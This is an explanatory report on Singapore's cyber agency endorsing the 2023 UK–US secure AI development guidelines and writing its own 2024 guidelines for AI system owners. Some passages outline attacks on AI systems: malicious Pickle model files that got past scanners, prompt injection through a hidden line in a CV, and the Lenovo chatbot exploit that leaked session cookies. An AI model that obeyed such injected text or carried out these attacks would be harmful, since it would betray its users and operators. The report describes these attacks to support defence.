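# Singapore's endorsement of the 2023 Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, and the guidance that followed

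## What Singapore endorsed in November 2023, and what the endorsement meant

On 27 November 2023 the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) endorsed the Guidelines for Secure AI System Development, a 20-page document of advice on protecting AI systems from attackers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) led the work and developed the text with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the document, including these two. The guidelines are voluntary and do not bind the governments whose agencies signed. They are mainly for organisations that build AI systems and offer them to others.

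CSA is Singapore's national cyber agency. It was formed in 2015, is part of the Prime Minister's Office and is managed by the digital ministry, according to the agency profile in a later press release, *CSA Releases An Addendum To Support System Owners In Securing Agentic AI*. It oversees national cybersecurity and works with the lead body in each sector to protect critical infrastructure. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. CISA is part of the US Department of Homeland Security and defends American digital and physical infrastructure.

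CISA announced the guidelines on Sunday 26 November, and the NCSC and CSA followed the next day. Earlier that month, on 1 and 2 November, the UK had hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which Singapore attended. The declaration agreed there concerns "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced general-purpose models, but the guidelines are broader. CISA described them as applying to all types of AI system, and NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development* uses "AI" to mean machine learning of any kind, which includes a bank's fraud detector as well as a chatbot. Security by design linked the two events. The summit had stressed it, and Claire W's blog post for the NCSC, *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, called it the key principle behind the guidelines.

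Singapore was already working with both lead countries on AI. Five days before CSA's announcement, the Ministry of Communications and Information listed the Bletchley Declaration and a joint exercise with the US in a written parliamentary answer, *Government's Approach and Policy on Governing Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023). The exercise had matched AI Verify, Singapore's toolkit for testing AI systems, against the AI Risk Management Framework of the US standards institute NIST. The ministry planned to continue working with both countries through a research partnership with the UK's AI Safety Institute and an AI governance group with the US.

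### The security terms

"Secure by design" means that the maker of a product builds security in from the start and takes responsibility for its customers' security, instead of leaving them to find and patch vulnerabilities. The NCSC and CISA took the principle from a guide for software in general, which CISA and its partners first published in April 2023. "Secure by default" is narrower and means that the product arrives with its safest settings already on. Under the AI guidelines, the safest setting should ideally be the only one available, and where users do have a choice, the default should withstand common threats.

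Adversarial machine learning, the part specific to AI, covers attacks on a system's learning components, such as corrupting its training data ("data poisoning") or crafting inputs that mislead it. Janil Puthucheary, Singapore's Senior Minister of State for Digital Development and Information, gave two well-known examples in a speech to security professionals, *Opening Address by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the AiSP AI Security Summit* (2024). Researchers at MIT made a 3D-printed turtle that an AI system mistook for a rifle from several angles, and researchers at McAfee made small changes to speed-limit signs that fooled a driving system Tesla had formerly used. Such weaknesses are hard to fix with ordinary patching because they lie in what the model has learned to associate with a shape or a sign. The NCSC and CISA define the category more broadly, to include the hardware, software, workflows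 and supply chains around the model.

### Who endorsed it, and how many

The published figures for endorsers differ, mostly because officials counted different things. The document lists 21 partner agencies, including CSA. Adding the NCSC and CISA makes 23, the number given in CISA's announcement and on CSA's web page for the release, *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023). The 23 agencies come from only 18 countries because the US had three (CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI) and Estonia, Japan and Poland had two each. The British press release, NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, lists only 22 agencies because it leaves out Poland's digital ministry.

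All G7 members took part, as did Chile, Nigeria, Israel and South Korea. Singapore was the only Southeast Asian country. China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, is not among the 18 countries. The European Union did not sign as a body, although agencies from six of its member states did.

The NCSC and CISA separately acknowledge 17 organisations that "contributed to the development" of the text, including Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Alan Turing Institute and RAND. None is Singaporean. Computer Weekly's *NCSC publishes landmark guidelines on AI cyber security* reported that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had endorsed and co-sealed the document. This is wrong, because the seals belong to government bodies and the PDF does not mention Amazon. The number of contributors also varies by source. Brodie, a lawyer at the firm Gowling WLG, counted 19,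 including Amazon, and the copy published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) lists 16, omitting the AI company Inflection.

### What co-sealing committed Singapore to

An agency co-seals another agency's publication by adding its own name and emblem to it as an endorsement. Cyber agencies do this often. CSA had done so six weeks earlier, in October 2023, when it was one of eight new co-sealers of the updated software guide on security by design, according to CSA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023).

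A co-seal has only as much force as the document it endorses, and these guidelines have very little. The NCSC and CISA "recommend" and "urge", and they concede that not every guideline will apply to every organisation. They and the other authoring agencies provide the information "as is" and accept no liability for loss or damage from its use, except where the law requires it. No clause requires a co-sealing government to legislate, report progress or check what companies do. The guidelines also set no deadline and no penalty for developers who ignore them.

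Claire W wrote that the two lead agencies, the NCSC and CISA, "commit to regularly reviewing these guidelines". This was the only promise about the future, and the 21 partners made no matching pledge.

CSA has binding powers under Singapore's Cybersecurity Act over the computer systems behind essential services, but it did not use them here. Its web page for the release consists of a sentence on who endorsed the document and two paragraphs taken from the document's summary. By endorsing the document, CSA publicly gave its professional judgement that the advice was sound. That may carry some weight with a Singaporean company choosing among many AI checklists, but it created no new legal duty for the company.

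### "Historic agreement" or common sense

The officials who launched the guidelines used grander language. Alejandro Mayorkas, then US Secretary of Homeland Security, called them a "historic agreement" on what developers must invest in. Jen Easterly, then director of CISA, spoke of a "collective commitment" by governments across the world. The NCSC's press release listed the agencies under the heading "international signatories", which suggests a treaty.

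In *US, Britain, other countries ink agreement to make AI 'secure by design'*, Satter and Bartz of Reuters reported that the agreement was non-binding and consisted mostly of general recommendations, such as monitoring systems for abuse and vetting software suppliers. They described it as one of a series of government initiatives on AI, "few of which carry teeth", and noted that it did not address the appropriate uses of AI or how developers gather the data that feeds their models.

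Reuters was plainly right about the guidelines' legal force. The omissions are also real, but they are a weaker criticism because the NCSC and CISA set out to write security advice and expressly left tests for safety and fairness out of scope. The guidelines cover documenting training data and protecting it from tampering, but leave the question of whether a developer had any right to collect it to other rules. We therefore can't infer Singapore's position on issues such as copyright or the use of AI in hiring from its endorsement.

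Another complaint was that the advice was old. SiliconANGLE's *Cross-government cybersecurity best practices announced for safer AI development* (2023) called it a "curious collection of common sense suggestions" that repeated long-held security principles. Mayorkas had used the words "common sense" as praise. Both descriptions fit, because the NCSC and CISA deliberately aligned the text with existing guidance on secure software.

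The best argument for a voluntary text is that it can be produced quickly. Paul Brucciani, an adviser at the security firm WithSecure, told Computer Weekly that this is because guidelines need no legislation. He compared AI in its early days to blown glass, which can take any shape while fluid but keeps that shape once cool. In a June 2023 speech reported by Tech Wire Asia (2023), Lindy Cameron, then head of the NCSC, argued that much of today's digital infrastructure rests on insecure foundations and that developers cannot count on retrofitting security into AI years later. If she is right, modest advice in 2023 could be more useful than a strict law introduced after the systems are in place.

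Voluntary guidance can also lead to binding rules. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* (2023) described the earlier software guide as a precursor to the Biden administration's push to make software makers liable for security flaws. That expectation concerned American law, and CSA gave no similar hint about Singapore in its announcement.

Having one text is also useful. Easterly told Reuters it was important that so many countries had affirmed that security comes first at the design stage, ahead of features, speed to market and cost. When agencies in 18 countries recommend the same practices, a developer selling across borders has one list to work through, and a buyer in any of those countries can cite that list to a supplier. This only works if buyers ask, and the guidelines give them no power to make suppliers comply.

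### CSA's part in the drafting

It is unclear how much of the text CSA wrote, and Singapore's official accounts do not quite match. The account that gives CSA the smallest role is Puthucheary's speech of 16 October 2024, *Keynote Address by SMS Janil Puthucheary at the SICW High Level Panel*, delivered the day after CSA launched its own AI security guidelines. He said Singapore "was also invited to co-seal" a document developed by the NCSC and CISA, so on that account CSA joined a text that others had produced. In a July 2024 speech, he said that CSA had co-sealed guidelines "developed with" the two lead agencies, which could mean that CSA helped to develop them or only that the NCSC and CISA did.

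The strongest claim is CSA's own, that it "had contributed to, and co-sealed international guidelines" with the UK, the US, Australia and others. It appears in CSA's *Journey To Trustworthy And Secure AI*, an article with no named author that was first published on the Singapore Computer Society's website on 30 August 2024 and later reproduced by the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants (ISCA). But the sentence covers two publications, one from November 2023 and one from January 2024, so CSA might have contributed mainly to the second. A very similar passage in ETHOS's *AI* (2025), an article in a Singapore civil service journal, covers only the November document and uses only the verb "co-sealed". This is weak evidence, because the journal also gets the document's title wrong, but it supports the same reading as Puthucheary's "invited".

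The British accounts give the partners more credit. In the press release, the NCSC said the two lead agencies developed the guidelines "in cooperation with" industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries. It quoted two British and two American officials but nobody from Singapore. When CISA released the updated software guide in October, David Koh, CSA's chief executive, said on the record that his agency was proud to work with its partners "to develop the guide". No comparable statement from him accompanied the AI guidelines. CSA's review of the year, *Singapore Cyber Landscape 2023* (2024), does not include the guidelines among its examples of the agency's work on AI security, though it presents the list as a selection.

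CSA most likely saw the guidelines before release and had some chance to comment, since it agreed to put its emblem on them. No published document shows when CSA received the invitation, whether it proposed changes, or which passages, if any, it wrote.

Joint cyber publications normally leave it unclear which agency led the work. Canbaz, Otal and colleagues (2025), in *Who Coordinates U.S. Cyber Defense?*, mapped nine joint threat advisories that CISA issued between November 2024 and August 2025, with 41 agencies among the co-authors. CISA and the FBI appeared on all nine, and the NCSC was among the five best-connected agencies. However, the method assumes that every agency named on an advisory worked with every other, and the researchers call the question of who coordinates behind the scenes "opaque". Threat advisories differ from design guidance, but the list of agencies on the 2023 guidelines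 doesn't show who drafted them either.

The clearest reference to Singapore's work in the guidelines is AI Verify, which is listed twice in the further reading. One entry describes it as a framework and toolkit for checking AI systems against internationally recognised principles through standardised tests. The other lists it as one of six open-source projects for security testing, alongside tools from IBM and Microsoft, and credits Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the agency behind it. CSA had contributed security principles to AI Verify, so it had a reason to suggest the toolkit. The reading list has three publications by Germany's cyber agency, another co-sealer, which would be consistent with partners suggesting their own material. But it also includes entries from the EU's cyber agency and the Center for AI Safety, which were not partners, so the lead agencies may just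 as well have found AI Verify themselves. Under the disclaimer, links are provided for information only and are not recommendations.

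## What the 2023 Guidelines ask of AI developers

The 2023 Guidelines contain 17 recommendations, grouped by the four stages of an AI system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They apply to all machine learning, which the NCSC and CISA define as software that recognises patterns in data without a human programming the rules, and uses statistical reasoning to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. They do not cover systems that follow hand-written rules.

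The 2023 Guidelines are mainly for "providers". A provider is any person, public authority, agency or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A bank that hires a contractor to build a fraud detector and runs it under the bank's name is a provider, even if nobody on its staff can train a model. The two agencies aimed the text primarily at providers who use a hosted model or reach one through an application programming interface (API), a connection that lets one company's software send requests to another's.

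### Who answers for security

In the simplest arrangement, a provider builds and maintains the system, and a user enters inputs and reads the outputs. The NCSC and CISA consider this increasingly uncommon, because providers now take software, data, models and remote services from other companies. A company in the middle of such a chain is both a user of its supplier's model and a provider to its own customers. Usually neither the company nor its customers can see or know enough about the model to judge the risks.

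The 2023 Guidelines apply secure by design to the whole AI supply chain, so providers of AI components should take responsibility for the security of users further down the chain. Where a provider cannot remove a risk, it should tell those users what risk they and their own customers are accepting, and advise them on using the component securely.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* traced this principle to the US National Cybersecurity Strategy, which also called for legal liability. The guidelines adopt the principle but not the call for liability.

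Resilient Cyber's *CISA and NCSC's Take on Secure AI Development* compared the arrangement to cloud computing, where the host and the customer each secure their own part. It also pointed out that, although the guidelines tell providers to hold suppliers to the same standards as for other software, the people who maintain free, open-source software are not suppliers. They have no contract with the companies that download their work and no duty to meet anyone's standards. The downloading company is left to do the checking, which is roughly the outcome the principle was meant to avoid.

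### Design

Two of the four design recommendations, training staff to recognise threats to AI and modelling the threats to the system, are standard security practice. Threat modelling means working out who might attack the system, how, and what harm would follow. In another, the agencies ask providers choosing a model to consider its complexity and where the model and its training data came from. A large, complex model may perform better, but a simpler one is easier to interpret when something goes wrong.

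The longest recommendation is to design for security as well as for function and performance, starting with whether AI is the right tool for the task. It also calls for providers to treat imported models as untrusted code. Model files consist mostly of numbers, but some formats also hold instructions for rebuilding the model. Python's Pickle format is the best-known example. When a program loads a Pickle file, it executes those instructions in order, and they can call almost any function on the computer. An attacker can add an instruction that runs a system command when the victim loads the model.

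The danger remains. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, contained Pickle models in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories, but counted only those created between July 2025 and June 2026, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. They are consistent with new projects moving to safer formats such as SafeTensors, which stores only the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), while many older files stay in use.

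The guidelines recommend scanning imported models and isolating them, and the evidence supports doing both. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners. Qin and colleagues found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Isolation limits the damage when a scanner misses a malicious model or when staff tired of false alarms start ignoring its warnings.

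The same recommendation covers AI components that trigger actions, such as changing files or sending output to other systems. Providers should restrict what these components can do, using fail-safes outside the model if necessary. In December 2025 David C, an NCSC technical director, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why such limits matter. A language model receives its developer's instructions and any outside text as a single stream, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between them. A job applicant could hide a line in a CV telling a recruiter's model to approve the application, and the model might do so. Security specialists call this prompt injection, and David C argues that it may never have a complete fix. Ordinary code around the model is more dependable protection. For instance, a payment function can reject any sum above a fixed limit, whatever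 the model outputs.

### Development

During development, providers should secure their supply chain, protect their assets, document their work and manage their technical debt. They should have alternatives ready for mission-critical systems in case a supplier fails to meet security standards. The assets to protect include some that a conventional software team might not expect, such as prompts, user feedback and records of the model's unsafe capabilities. Providers should also treat logs as sensitive data.

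The documentation should cover where the training data came from, what the system is for, its limitations, its guardrails and how it might fail. Without a record of its data sources, a team will struggle after an attack to work out which models a poisoned dataset has affected.

Technical debt is the extra work that engineering shortcuts create later. The NCSC and CISA expect AI teams to have a lot of it, because AI development moves in rapid cycles and lacks well-established protocols. The agencies ask teams to track it from the start, but not to avoid it altogether.

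### Deployment

The first of the five deployment recommendations is that providers secure their infrastructure by controlling access to models, data and training pipelines, and by separating environments that hold sensitive code or data. The next is that they protect the model itself against tampering and theft.

The agencies recommend publishing cryptographic hashes or signatures of model files and datasets as soon as training ends, so that others can detect tampering. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, even slightly, the fingerprint changes, so a recipient can recalculate it and compare. But an attacker who can replace the file on a website may be able to replace the published hash too. A digital signature addresses this because only the holder of a private key can produce it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*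 (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common format in which one signature covers a list of hashes for all of a model's files, so the tools for following this advice have improved since 2023. A valid signature proves only that the file is the one its publisher signed, and it will still be valid if someone poisoned the training data beforehand.

An attacker can steal a model's abilities without copying its file, by sending it many questions, collecting the answers and training another model to imitate them. The guidelines therefore also call for controls on the query interface. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI laboratories of copying abilities from its model Claude through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages around 700 exchanges per account, so a simple cap on each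 account might have caught little. Anthropic instead looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and near-identical prompts, and tightened its identity checks. The guidelines' advice is sound, but it leaves providers with the hard part of working out which controls would be effective.

Providers should also prepare for incidents, with trained responders and offline backups, and give customers good audit logs at no extra charge. They should release a system only after evaluating its security, for example through benchmarking and red teaming, in which testers attack the system as an adversary would. They should tell users about its known weaknesses. The last recommendation at this stage is to make safe use easy, through secure defaults and a clear statement of which parts of security are the user's job.

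### Operation and maintenance

Once the system is running, providers should monitor its behaviour and inputs. Changes in behaviour can reveal an intrusion, or just that real-world data no longer resembles the training data. Logs of inputs help investigators reconstruct an attack, but the logging must comply with privacy law.

The guidelines also call for automatic updates by default in every product. In ordinary software, these deliver security fixes to customers who would never install them by hand. But a new AI model may respond differently to the same prompt, weakening safeguards that a customer built around the old one. The agencies therefore recommend treating major changes as new versions, testing them again, and offering customers preview access and versioned APIs, which let them stay on a known version while they test the next. They do not specify how long a supplier should keep the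 old version running.

The final recommendation is to share lessons. Providers should take part in information-sharing groups, allow security researchers to look for and report vulnerabilities, and publish bulletins when the wider community needs to know.

### A customer-service assistant

Suppose a retailer builds an assistant that answers customers' questions and arranges refunds, using a model that another company runs and sells through an API. The guidelines address both companies as "you", so each has to work out which advice applies to it, based on what it controls.

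At the design stage, the retailer should first ask whether it needs a language model. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the British government commissioned for a later code, suggests that a simpler algorithm may suit a chatbot that only summarises text or gauges sentiment. If the retailer goes ahead, it should examine the supplier's security and decide what customer data may leave its own systems. It might require customers to log in and confirm before the assistant sends anything sensitive. It should also limit what the assistant can do, perhaps by letting it look up only the logged-in customer's orders and referring large refunds to a member of staff. The supplier should defend the API against attack, switch on the safest settings, and keep riskier capabilities off until it has explained them and customers have opted in.

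During development, the retailer documents the standing instructions it gives the model, tracks changes to them and protects the chat logs. If it can't tolerate an outage, it arranges a fallback. The supplier documents its training data and the model's limits and likely failures. The supplier should also hash the weights, but this does little for the retailer directly, because an API customer never receives the weights and so can't check them against the hash. The retailer has to rely on its earlier checks of the supplier.

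Before launch, the supplier tests the model and the retailer tests the assistant. The supplier's tests can't replace the retailer's, because the supplier has not seen the retailer's instructions, order database or website. A real example is Lenovo's assistant Lena, which ran on GPT-4, according to the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025). ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot* described how researchers at Cybernews used a single 400-character prompt to make Lena write its answer as web code with a broken image link. When the image failed to load, the code made the browser send its session cookies, which keep a person logged in, to an attacker's server. With a support agent's cookie, an attacker could have entered the support system without a password. The researchers reported the flaw on 22 July 2025, and Lenovo had dealt with it by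 18 August.

The weakness was in how Lenovo's own system handled the model's output, so testing GPT-4 alone would not have revealed it. The guidelines would have helped Lenovo only in part. They clearly ask for checks on data and inputs, but they ask for "effective guardrails" on outputs only "if necessary". A team reading quickly could miss the need to treat a model's output as untrusted, just like input from a stranger.

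After launch, the retailer logs prompts, watches for odd behaviour and repeats its tests when the model changes. The supplier gives notice of changes through previews and versioned APIs, provides audit logs and handles vulnerability reports. It should also warn the retailer about prompt injection, a risk it cannot remove. A small retailer has little power to insist on any of this. If a supplier won't meet its standards, the guidelines tell the retailer to follow its existing risk management policies, which may mean accepting the risk or finding another supplier.

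### Specific advice and matters of judgement

An outsider could fairly easily check whether a supplier follows some of the recommendations, such as those on publishing hashes, free audit logs, automatic updates and permission for security researchers. Much of the rest depends on what counts as "appropriate", a word the NCSC and CISA apply to access controls, restrictions on actions and security evaluation. They set no pass mark for tests, no limit on queries and no period for keeping logs. SiliconANGLE called the document "the barest of outlines", though one that a company could use to write its own security playbook.

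The guidelines' vagueness matters more if they come to be used in law. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine suggested that American regulators might use them to decide what counts as "reasonable" or "appropriate" security for AI. But on many points the guidelines only advise developers to do what is appropriate, which would not help regulators define the term.

The agencies could have been much more precise, as a later European standard shows. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which lists the guidelines among its references, turns many of the same ideas into "shall" provisions. For example, developers shall release hashes for model components that they make available to others, and an AI system shall receive only the permissions its function requires. A companion specification covers how to assess conformity. The standard also names the roles mainly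 responsible for most of its principles, and adds a stage for securely disposing of data and models, which the guidelines mention only briefly under technical debt. Even this standard sets no numerical limit on queries, which is defensible because no single figure would suit both a bank and a small charity. The 2023 text's failure to assign roles is a more serious fault, because its central principle is about who in the supply chain should do what.

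The agencies expect providers to test for safety and fairness before release, but they don't describe those tests because they left them out of scope. Some early readers missed this. Kevin Surace, chair of the security startup Token, told SiliconANGLE that the guidelines addressed bias in models and ways for consumers to identify AI-generated material, but none of the 17 recommendations deals with either. The boundary between security and safety is less clear for misuse, because providers are supposed to prevent malicious use of their systems, which safety teams also work on. But the retailer's assistant could resist every attack and still invent a refund policy or serve some customers worse than others, and the retailer would need other guidance to catch those problems.

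## How CSA wrote its own guidelines in 2024

Two months after endorsing the 2023 Guidelines, CSA co-sealed a second international document, for organisations that use AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre developed it with 14 other agencies from 10 countries, including CSA. CSA released it on 25 January on the web page *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). According to that page, the document summarises the main threats and offers mitigations to organisations that host AI systems themselves or use systems hosted by others. CSA had now backed advice for both makers and users of AI, but other agencies had led the work on both documents.

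On 3 July 2024 Puthucheary announced that CSA would release "Technical Guidelines for Securing AI Systems" for public consultation that month. He described them as voluntary, practical measures for system owners in Singapore that would complement existing resources. He also cited the November 2023 co-sealing as an example of CSA's work on guidelines for system owners making decisions about adopting AI, although the NCSC and CISA had written the 2023 guidelines mainly for providers.

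CSA opened the consultation on 31 July. In *Public Consultation on Securing AI Systems* (2024), it invited comments from international partners, organisations, industry professionals, academics and the public by 15 September. It published two drafts: the guidelines, which no longer had the word "Technical" in the title, and a longer Companion Guide. The final versions came out on 15 October, during Singapore International Cyber Week.

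### What the consultation changed

CSA received 28 submissions from technology companies, cybersecurity firms and professional associations, according to its press release, *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). The Straits Times' *Beware of rogue chatbots that introduce security risks* (2024) named Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and the security firm Ensign InfoSecurity among the respondents. CSA said the feedback had helped it give clearer advice and align the documents better with international standards, but gave no examples of either.

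The final text kept the draft's structure. The law firm Rajah & Tann's *Public Consultation on Proposed Guidelines to Secure AI Systems* (2024), a summary of the draft from August, lists the same four steps, five stages and 14 headings. The draft Companion Guide already had worked examples and checklists for each stage, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* (2024). Any changes must therefore be in the explanations under the headings or in the individual controls.

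Puthucheary had described the guidelines as being for system owners four weeks before the consultation opened. Suppliers such as Amazon and Microsoft, which sell AI services to the organisations that CSA was advising, therefore could not have used the consultation to persuade CSA to put the work on their customers.

### Four steps and 14 recommendations

CSA's *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* (2024) are for "system owners", the organisations that adopt AI systems or are considering it. The glossary does not define this term, so readers have to take its meaning from the statement of purpose. Like the 2023 text, the Guidelines are voluntary and do not cover safety or fairness. They also do not cover the use of AI for cyberattacks, disinformation and scams, whereas the NCSC and CISA had asked providers to prevent malicious use of their systems.

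CSA starts with a risk assessment because uses of AI vary too much for one set of measures to suit them all. The assessment has four steps:

1. Identify the security risks to the AI system, using best practice or the organisation's existing risk framework.
2. Decide which risks to address first, given their level, their impact and the resources available.
3. Choose security measures, for example from the Companion Guide, and put them in place.
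4. Evaluate the risk that remains, and either reduce it further or accept it.

Loh Chee Keong, CSA's lead consultant for AI security, told a meeting of security professionals in January 2025 that an organisation's existing risk management process can cover steps 1, 2 and 4. In his slides, *Securing AI systems* (2025), only step 3 is specific to AI. But CSA suggests assessing AI systems more often than conventional ones, because AI systems learn from data instead of following fixed rules.

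The 14 recommendations cover five stages:

- **Planning and design (2):** train staff, from developers to senior leaders, in the security risks of AI, and carry out a risk assessment.
- **Development (4):** secure the supply chain, consider security when choosing a model, track and protect AI assets, and secure the development environment.
- **Deployment (3):** secure the infrastructure, plan for incidents, and release systems only after security checks.
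- **Operations and maintenance (4):** monitor inputs, monitor outputs and behaviour, manage the risks of updates, and give users a way to report vulnerabilities.
- **End of life (1):** dispose of data and models securely.

The 14 recommendations fit on four pages, with a short paragraph for each. CSA calls them key issues to consider and says they contain no prescriptive controls or requirements.

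### The Companion Guide

The Companion Guide, which is also voluntary, provides the practical detail in 51 controls for decision-makers, developers and security teams. CSA worked on it with AI and security practitioners and drew on material from industry and academia, according to *Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing AI Systems* (2024), its web page for the two documents. Keeping the controls separate lets CSA revise them as attacks change without rewriting the principles, which it describes as "evergreen". CSA has nonetheless promised to update both documents, and Puthucheary called them a "first edition".

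Loh showed how an organisation would apply the controls to an example chatbot, which looks up relevant passages in a set of documents and passes them to a language model to write an answer. For each control, the organisation marks "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and notes what it has done.

Control 2.1.2 is to ensure that data, models and software libraries come from trusted sources. The chatbot passes because its documents come from official websites and its model from a trusted cloud provider. The evidence is its model card, a short document describing the model, its data and its tests. Control 3.3.2 is to benchmark and test models before use. The evidence is again the model card, which lists tests with standard questions, complex questions about the chatbot's subject, and potentially problematic inputs.

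Control 2.2.3, "Consider model hardening", is less convincing in practice. Hardening usually means changing the model so that it resists attack, for example by training it on hostile inputs, the method the NCSC and CISA mention. In Loh's example, the organisation marks "yes" because it has written a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) to limit its answers. These instructions don't change the model, and an attacker's text may override them. After Loh, Wong Onn Chee gave a talk at the same meeting on the Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks. Wong warned in a slide against using a system prompt as a security control.

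Other measures in the example make up for some of this weakness. A gateway in front of the model detects and filters attempted prompt injections, and a system manager regularly reviews the logs for odd answers in case an attack gets through. But the "yes" beside control 2.2.3 still overstates what the organisation has done to the model.

### How the 2023 and 2024 texts compare

CSA's press release says the agency developed both documents by "referencing" international guidelines and standards. It lists the 2023 Guidelines, NIST's Risk Management Framework, OWASP's list of the top ten machine-learning risks, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the American research organisation MITRE. The 2024 Guidelines do not mention the 2023 Guidelines, and their footnotes cite only OWASP, NIST and MITRE.

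CSA very probably worked from the 2023 text when it drafted parts of its 2024 guidelines, though some of the shared phrases could have come from a common source. "Identify, track and protect your assets" in 2023 became "Identify, track and protect AI-related assets" in 2024, and both texts then call for processes to track, authenticate, version-control and secure them. The headings on choosing a model differ by only a few words, and both texts recommend releasing systems only after "appropriate and effective" security evaluation.

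Twelve of the 17 recommendations from 2023 have a clear counterpart in CSA's 2024 guidelines, and the other five have no heading of their own. CSA split one of the twelve, on infrastructure, into separate recommendations for development and deployment, and added one on disposal, for a total of 14. The table sets out the main similarities and differences.

| Subject | 2023 Guidelines | 2024 Guidelines |
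|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Hold suppliers to the organisation's standards for other software; have a fallback for critical systems | Ensure that suppliers follow security policies and recognised standards, or manage the risk in another way |
| AI assets | Track, authenticate, version-control and secure them; be able to restore a known good state | Almost the same, without the point about restoring |
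| Choice of model | Consider complexity, interpretability, training data and origin | Consider complexity, interpretability and the sensitivity of training data |
| Incidents | Plan for response, escalation and remediation; train responders; keep offline backups; give customers free audit logs | Plan for response, escalation and remediation |
| Updates | Automate them by default; offer previews and versioned APIs | Consider and manage the risks of model updates |
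| Vulnerability reports | Allow security researchers to investigate; share lessons widely | Give users a way to report findings |
| End of life | Brief mention of decommissioning, under technical debt | Separate stage for disposing of data and models |
| Designing for security | Own heading, including whether AI suits the task and limits on its actions | No heading |
| Protecting the model | Own heading, including hashes and controls on queries | No heading; model theft appears among the threats |
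| Documentation | Own heading | No heading |
| Technical debt | Own heading | Not mentioned |
| Making safe use easy | Own heading, including secure defaults and a clear statement of users' duties | No heading; secure defaults appear under infrastructure |

The new disposal stage is an improvement because a company that retires a chatbot may still hold the customer records used to train it, and the model may have memorised some of them. CSA warns that improper disposal can lead to data breaches and recommends destroying data and models in line with the relevant standards or regulations.

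In several other rows, CSA kept the subject but dropped what a supplier owes its customers, including free audit logs, previews of new models and versioned APIs. The omission makes sense in a document for buyers, who can't provide these things to themselves, but CSA doesn't tell buyers to ask for them either.

The advice on software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software, changed in a similar way. The NCSC and CISA recommend them to providers as documentation, while CSA recommends them to system owners as a way to check a supplier's components. System owners can only check a list that the supplier has written, so CSA's advice depends on suppliers following the earlier guidelines.

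The Companion Guide restores some of what the 2024 Guidelines leave out. Loh's chatbot example uses a model card as evidence for two controls, so documentation returns in practice, at least in this case. The example also limits how quickly users can send queries. Loh gave this as a defence against denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working, but it would also slow someone trying to copy the model through its answers. The five controls in his example do not cover technical debt or making safe use easy, though some of the other 46 might.

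### From provider to system owner

CSA's guidelines differ from the 2023 Guidelines most in who is supposed to act on them. Loh's slides describe the 2023 Guidelines as high-level principles for AI service providers and developers, whereas CSA wrote for the organisations that adopt their products.

The two groups overlap. A bank that commissions a fraud detector and runs it under its own name is a provider under the 2023 definition and a system owner under CSA's. The 2023 text also uses CSA's term in its first recommendation, that "system owners and senior leaders" should understand the threats. The change matters most for an organisation that buys a finished product for its staff, such as an AI tool that summarises meetings, because CSA addresses it directly. In the 2023 text it is a user, whose security is mainly the provider's responsibility, because it did not develop the tool and does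 not offer it to anyone.

There is a good case for doing so. Most organisations in Singapore that adopt AI probably buy it or build on another company's model, and most companies that make the leading models are abroad. CSA has a better chance of influencing a Singaporean hospital or retailer than a laboratory in California. Buyers also make security decisions that suppliers can't make for them, such as who may use a chatbot and which databases to connect to it. CSA warns that hardening the model alone is not enough, and the flaw in how Lenovo handled its assistant's output supports this.

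The drawback is that buyers often can't see what they need to judge, which is why the NCSC and CISA made providers responsible. CSA asks system owners to assess and monitor their AI supply chain and to consider the sensitivity of a model's training data, but a company that uses a model through an API can rarely inspect that data. Wong's slides describe users of closed-source language models as "at the mercy of" the vendor for supply-chain vulnerabilities. In Loh's example, the organisation deals with this by choosing a cloud provider it trusts. That is reasonable, but it relies on the provider's reputation and gives the buyer no way to check the model.

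CSA also applies "secure by design" to buyers instead of providers, saying that the principle will enable system owners to manage risks "upstream", or before problems arise. This gives buyers more of the work, although CSA never says that suppliers should do less.

CSA thought that buyers needed help from others to secure AI. On the day it published the 2024 Guidelines, it also released *Discussion Paper on Securing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) with Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. The paper, subtitled "A Collective Responsibility", discusses the roles that different players should take. But a discussion paper gives a buyer little to hold a supplier to. The 2023 Guidelines are more useful for that, and a Singaporean company negotiating a contract would do well to use them as a list of requests. CSA's endorsement gives those requests some support, but the company would have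 to find the 2023 Guidelines itself, since the 2024 Guidelines do not refer to them.

### Who keeps the logs

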